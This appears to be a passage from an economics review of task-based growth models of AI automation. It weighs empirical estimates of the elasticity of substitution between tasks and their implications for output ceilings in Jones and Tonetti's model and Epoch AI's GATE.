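Two other studies they cite give higher estimates of the elasticity of substitution. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval measure how individual US manufacturing plants respond to local wages, then combine the plants, allowing for customers who switch between them, and get 0.5 to 0.7. Alwyn Young gets about 0.4 to 0.5 from a production function that includes capital, labour and intermediate inputs such as materials.

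All these estimates are below the 1.0 that Jones and Tonetti's model implies for the long run. The studies may miss most of the reassignment of tasks because it takes decades, in which case their estimates are close to σ itself. If they do capture it, σ must be well below the estimates, and firms must reassign tasks less readily than the model implies. The published estimates alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

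Anders Humlum comes closer to measuring the quantity used in the task models. He used Danish records that link firms to their employees between 1995 and 2015, with unusually detailed occupation codes, to estimate how firms shift between groups of workers, such as production staff and engineers, when relative wages change. Wages and a firm's productivity may move together, which complicates the estimate, so Humlum uses wages and hiring from the year before, which can't reflect productivity surprises that the firm had yet to experience.

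Humlum's estimate is 0.49, and he knew of no earlier estimate for worker tasks inside firms. Modellers who set σ at 0.5 often cite it. But his "tasks" are whole occupations, and engineers can take over some of production workers' duties when wages change. This figure too may therefore be higher than the elasticity between individual tasks.

The next table shows how much the choice matters. The last column gives the output ceiling if the estimate were σ itself, with machines doing 90 percent of tasks and workers moving to the rest. The ceiling is a multiple of output in an economy without machines (own arithmetic). GATE's default value is based on Knoblach and colleagues' survey.

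| Source | What the elasticity connects | Estimate | Output ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | Capital and labour, corrected mean | 0.3 | 27 |
| Young | Capital and labour, US industries | 0.4–0.5 | 46–100 |
| Humlum | Groups of workers, Danish firms | 0.49 | 91 |
| Oberfield and Raval | Capital and labour, US manufacturing | 0.5–0.7 | 100–2,150 |
| Knoblach and colleagues | Capital and labour, whole economies | 0.45–0.87 | 66–49 million |

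The elasticity of substitution between tasks affects the pace of growth less than it affects the ceiling. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies the growth produced by a given automation rate by 2.3.

Some estimates are above 1. *Robots and Wage Polarization* (Adachi 2024) uses prices of imported robots and finds that robots replace production workers more easily than general capital goods do. A 10 percent fall in the cost of using robots lowers wages in US production and transport occupations by 1.2 percent. But this is substitution between a robot and a person who could do the same work, which the task model already assumes is perfect. Even a very high estimate would therefore be compatible with a σ of 0.3 between different tasks, such as welding and quality control.

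Estimates above 1 *between* occupations or broad groups of tasks would be a more serious challenge, because with σ above 1 there is no output ceiling. But these estimates also include customers switching between products. When waiters become expensive, some customers buy frozen meals instead, so the economy uses fewer waiters and more factory workers, even though no restaurant has found a way to replace a waiter with a factory worker. Over long periods and broad categories, such switches could push the measured elasticity above 1 while the tasks behind any single product remain complements. Economic growth depends both on how products are made and on which products people buy, which is a reason to doubt that one value of σ fits both a single workplace and the whole economy.

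### How GATE arrived at its value

Epoch AI set the default ρ in *GATE* by averaging the values at the two ends of Knoblach and colleagues' range. An elasticity (σ) of 0.45 corresponds to a ρ of about −1.22, and one of 0.87 to about −0.15. Epoch AI gives the average as −0.65, but it is about −0.69. Correcting this lowers σ only from 0.61 to 0.59 (own arithmetic).

The bigger problem with the average is that it uses an elasticity between capital and labour in place of σ. By Jones and Tonetti's reasoning, this makes the average too high and GATE's bottlenecks too weak. GATE also sets the elasticity between ordinary capital and the bundle of labour tasks to 1, which is above the survey's entire range. It therefore uses the evidence on capital and labour only for the tasks within labour.

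### Can past growth pin σ down?

Growth accounting can't determine σ unless the automation rate, x, is known, because the two enter only through x/(1 − σ). Rapid automation with severe bottlenecks can therefore produce the same growth statistics as slow automation with mild ones. Suppose people got 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year after 1950, as Jones and Tonetti assume, and no other factors helped or hurt growth. With ChatGPT's estimate of x, 1.7 percent a year, the US record then fits a σ of about 0.05. If the true x was half that, it fits a σ of about 0.55 (own arithmetic).

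### What happened to computers

Jones and Tonetti offer separate evidence that doesn't depend on x. The share of US business income paid to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the dot-com years of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power has grown enormously. Jones says the share fell because price declines outweighed the spread of computers into everything.

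This is good evidence that σ is below 1. If it were above 1, buyers would have used so much more computing as its price fell that its share of their spending rose. New uses would have raised that share further.

It is much weaker evidence for any particular value of σ. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of a given amount of computing has fallen tenfold since 2000 relative to other prices. If computers had taken on no new tasks, their share of income would have dropped from 4.3 percent to 0.9 percent with σ at 0.3. To match the actual share of 3.0 percent, σ would have to be about 0.84 (own arithmetic).

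Computers have taken on new tasks since 2000, from giving directions to selling plane tickets. But for σ to be as low as 0.3, about 70 percent of today's income from computers would have to come from tasks they didn't do in 2000 (own arithmetic). That is possible, but it can't be confirmed from the income share alone. The share can also rise for a few years while computer prices are falling fast, as it did in the late 1990s.

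Jones and Tonetti estimate that total capital's share of US business income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, while computers' share fell by a little over one percentage point. Some of the rise may be higher profits, which their method counts as capital income, but computers are still a poor guide to machines in general.

### Assisting workers and replacing them

Computers have mostly taken over parts of jobs and left a person in charge of the rest. In Jones's example, people still decide which matrix the computer should invert. If AI starts making those decisions too, the share of income going to machines could change quite differently than it has so far.

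When a firm hands over a task gradually, the machine costs about as much as the worker did, so all the income attached to the task moves to the machine's owner. Labour earned 58 percent of US business income in 2023. If AI took over 2 percent of human tasks with average wages, about 1.2 percentage points of income would move to machines, which is almost as much as computers' share of income fell in a quarter of a century (own arithmetic). The machines' share would later shrink as AI became cheaper at those tasks. We can learn about this later decline from the record of computers, but very little about how fast machines can take over new tasks.

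Jones uses radiology as an example of AI that assists workers. Because radiologists do more than read scans, there are more of them now, with higher pay, than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car can do their whole job. The two outcomes can differ even if σ is the same, since radiologists still have tasks that the machine's output complements and drivers would not.

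Coey suggests that assistance could also matter if people and machines did the bottleneck tasks together. A nurse might look after more patients, for instance, with an AI system that monitors all of them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, a person or a machine does each task alone, and a better computer doesn't make anyone better at a purely human task.

In the growth formula this would raise g₀, the rate at which people get better at their tasks. If g₀ rose from 0.5 percent a year to 3 percent, growth would be 2.5 percentage points higher whatever the value of σ (own arithmetic). That would more than double the US trend, even if no more tasks were automated. To reach 10 percent growth this way, though, people would have to get better at their remaining tasks about as fast as machines have improved relative to people in the computer industry.

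### Aiming research at the bottlenecks

Coey objects that inventors in Jones and Tonetti's model can't aim at the bottlenecks. This objection is to one assumption, that a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task, in data entry as much as in nursing. Jones and Tonetti concede, when they discuss what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950, that research effort presumably shifts when tasks can be automated.

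Research aimed at the hardest tasks would work like a smaller μ, because difficulty would rise less steeply along the list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti give an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year in the slow case. If such research halved μ while wages kept rising at the same pace relative to machine costs, that rate would double to 3.4 percent (own arithmetic), most of the way to the 4 percent they give for the start of the fast case. This would not require any change in σ or in the overall rate of new ideas.

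Something similar happens in *Data-Driven Automation*, where strong complementarity draws machines to the tasks with the least data. Doing these tasks generates data as a by-product, so the market directs some learning towards bottlenecks by itself. A planner would direct more, because a firm ignores the future value of its data to others when choosing what to produce.

Yet bottlenecks disappear slowly in this model. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks as a power law in time. In the simplest power law, if the share halves between year 10 and year 20, it halves again by year 40 and again by year 80, whereas a constant automation rate would halve it every ten years. Under the power law, the automation rate keeps falling, and so does the growth it produces. People keep the remaining tasks, even those that machines could do, because computing power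 is too expensive to use on them.

Once the economy can build more machines, however, growth in the model explodes in finite time, even when tasks are strong complements and returns to data diminish steeply. So directing effort at bottlenecks may keep them from being permanent, but how quickly they disappear depends heavily on investment.

### Redesigning the work

A fixed list of tasks also rules out much of what firms do when they get a new machine, such as reorganizing work so that some tasks are no longer needed. A warehouse can use flat robots that carry shelves to a packer, so that nobody has to walk to the shelves. Eliminating that task helps output as much as a robot that walked there perfectly would.

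Jones and Tonetti would call this a new procedure for an old task, getting the item to the packer. In their model, it raises machine productivity and leaves σ unchanged. They also point out that when tasks are complements, adding one can easily reduce output, because the new task might hold up the others. By the same logic, a redesign that removes a difficult step could be worth more than a better machine for an easy one.

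*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models how firms divide work between people and AI. Production is a sequence of steps, and AI can carry out an unbroken run of them, called a chain. Firms group steps into tasks and tasks into jobs, weighing the gains from specialisation against the cost of coordination. The usual logic of comparative advantage can fail in this model. For example, a firm might let AI do a step that a person does better, because handing the work to the person and back would cost more than AI's mistakes.

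If firms reorganise in this way, economists' estimates of σ from past data describe the old arrangement. The outside review of GATE that Epoch AI published criticises the model's fixed ρ and warns that many of the model's qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed greatly across the economy.

However, fast growth may be less likely if capital can replace labour more easily in some parts of the economy than in others. *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Caunedo, Jaume and Keller, 2023) measures the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour for each occupation and finds large differences. If firms first automate the parts of the economy where substitution is easiest, the remaining tasks will be the hardest to do without. The effective σ would then fall as automation proceeded, and a model that held σ constant at its average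 would overestimate growth in the later stages.

Reorganising is also slow and expensive. Humlum reports that only 31 percent of Danish manufacturing firms had adopted industrial robots almost 30 years after the robots arrived, even though adopters' sales rose by about 20 percent. The average adopter spent around $600,000 on robot machinery. As a rule of thumb, machinery is a third of the full cost and installation and integration make up the rest, which implies a total of about $1.8 million (own arithmetic).

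In the firms that did adopt robots, demand for production workers fell by around 20 percent within four years, while demand for engineers, researchers and skilled technicians rose by around 30 percent. The bottleneck had moved from production to technical work. AI that can do technical work might remove that bottleneck too, and software is easier to install than a welding robot, so the Danish evidence may overstate how long offices will take to reorganise.

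### Robots that can do almost anything

Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots by about 2030 and thinks σ will stop mattering once they have removed many human weak links at once. He argues that software is no longer the main obstacle to such robots and that the remaining work is fairly ordinary hardware engineering. As evidence on dexterity, he says better software has started to make up for the limits of robot hands.

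Tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list get harder gradually, so machines take them over a few at a time. But rewiring a house, changing a hospital bed and stacking a dishwasher may all require the same ability that robots now lack, and a robot that acquired it could take over all three within a few years.

If robots cut the share of tasks left to people from 19% to 2%, the output ceiling would rise 25-fold with σ at 0.3 and 90-fold with σ at 0.5 (own arithmetic). So σ would still affect how rich the economy could become, but given enough robots, it would hardly affect whether growth accelerated. Bayesian Investor is right on that narrower point.

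*Data-Driven Automation* gives some support to the idea that tasks could be automated together. It models "spillovers", in which data from one task can make machines better at a related task, which then produces more data for the next. If such a chain connects every pair of tasks, machines eventually do all of them, whatever the value of σ. The timing depends on the weakest connections. In one version of the model, machines quickly take over a closely connected core of tasks and keep getting better at them, while useful data takes a long time to reach the rest of the economy. Office work could turn out to be the core, with physical work outside it.

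Bayesian Investor accepts that people may go on caring for dementia patients and playing professional sport, but says an expanding industrial empire doesn't need these tasks. That is true for the output of factories and mines, but less so for GDP, which weights each product by what people spend on it. If robots made manufactured goods almost free, a larger share of spending would go to the services people still provide (Baumol's cost disease), and measured growth would slow even as the number of factories grew.

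### When half a job is worth nothing

AI may also deliver small gains at first for a reason unrelated to σ. Philip Trammell, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity*, argues that employers bundle tasks into jobs because doing one task makes a person better at related ones.

Suppose a programmer spends four hours a day writing code and four hours debugging it, and AI takes over the writing. If she can debug the AI's code as fast as her own, she finishes in four hours. But because she didn't write it, she has to work out what it does, which slows her down. At 80 percent of her usual speed, debugging takes five hours and she saves three. At half her usual speed, it takes eight hours and she saves no time (own arithmetic, from Trammell's example). Trammell says a study by Shen and Tamkin found much the same thing.

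No value of σ can produce that last result. Even if the two tasks were perfect complements, like left and right shoes, perfectly automating half the work would double the programmer's output, because she could spend the whole day on the other half. An economist who fitted the standard formula to data from her office would therefore find stronger bottlenecks than the formula can describe, and would badly underestimate the gain from also automating the debugging.

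Trammell expects automating the second half of a job to bring a much larger gain than automating the first. If machines can learn from their own and one another's experience, as a worker does, he also expects automating two jobs to have more than twice the effect of automating one. Marginal Revolution cites this as a reason to expect a slow take-off that might still end "all at once".

Two economies can therefore automate the same share of tasks with very different results. Suppose every job is like the programmer's, people debug unfamiliar code at half speed, and AI does 50 percent of all tasks. If AI does the first half of every job, output doesn't change. If it instead does half the jobs entirely, and the people who held them can move to the others, output doubles even with σ at zero (own arithmetic).
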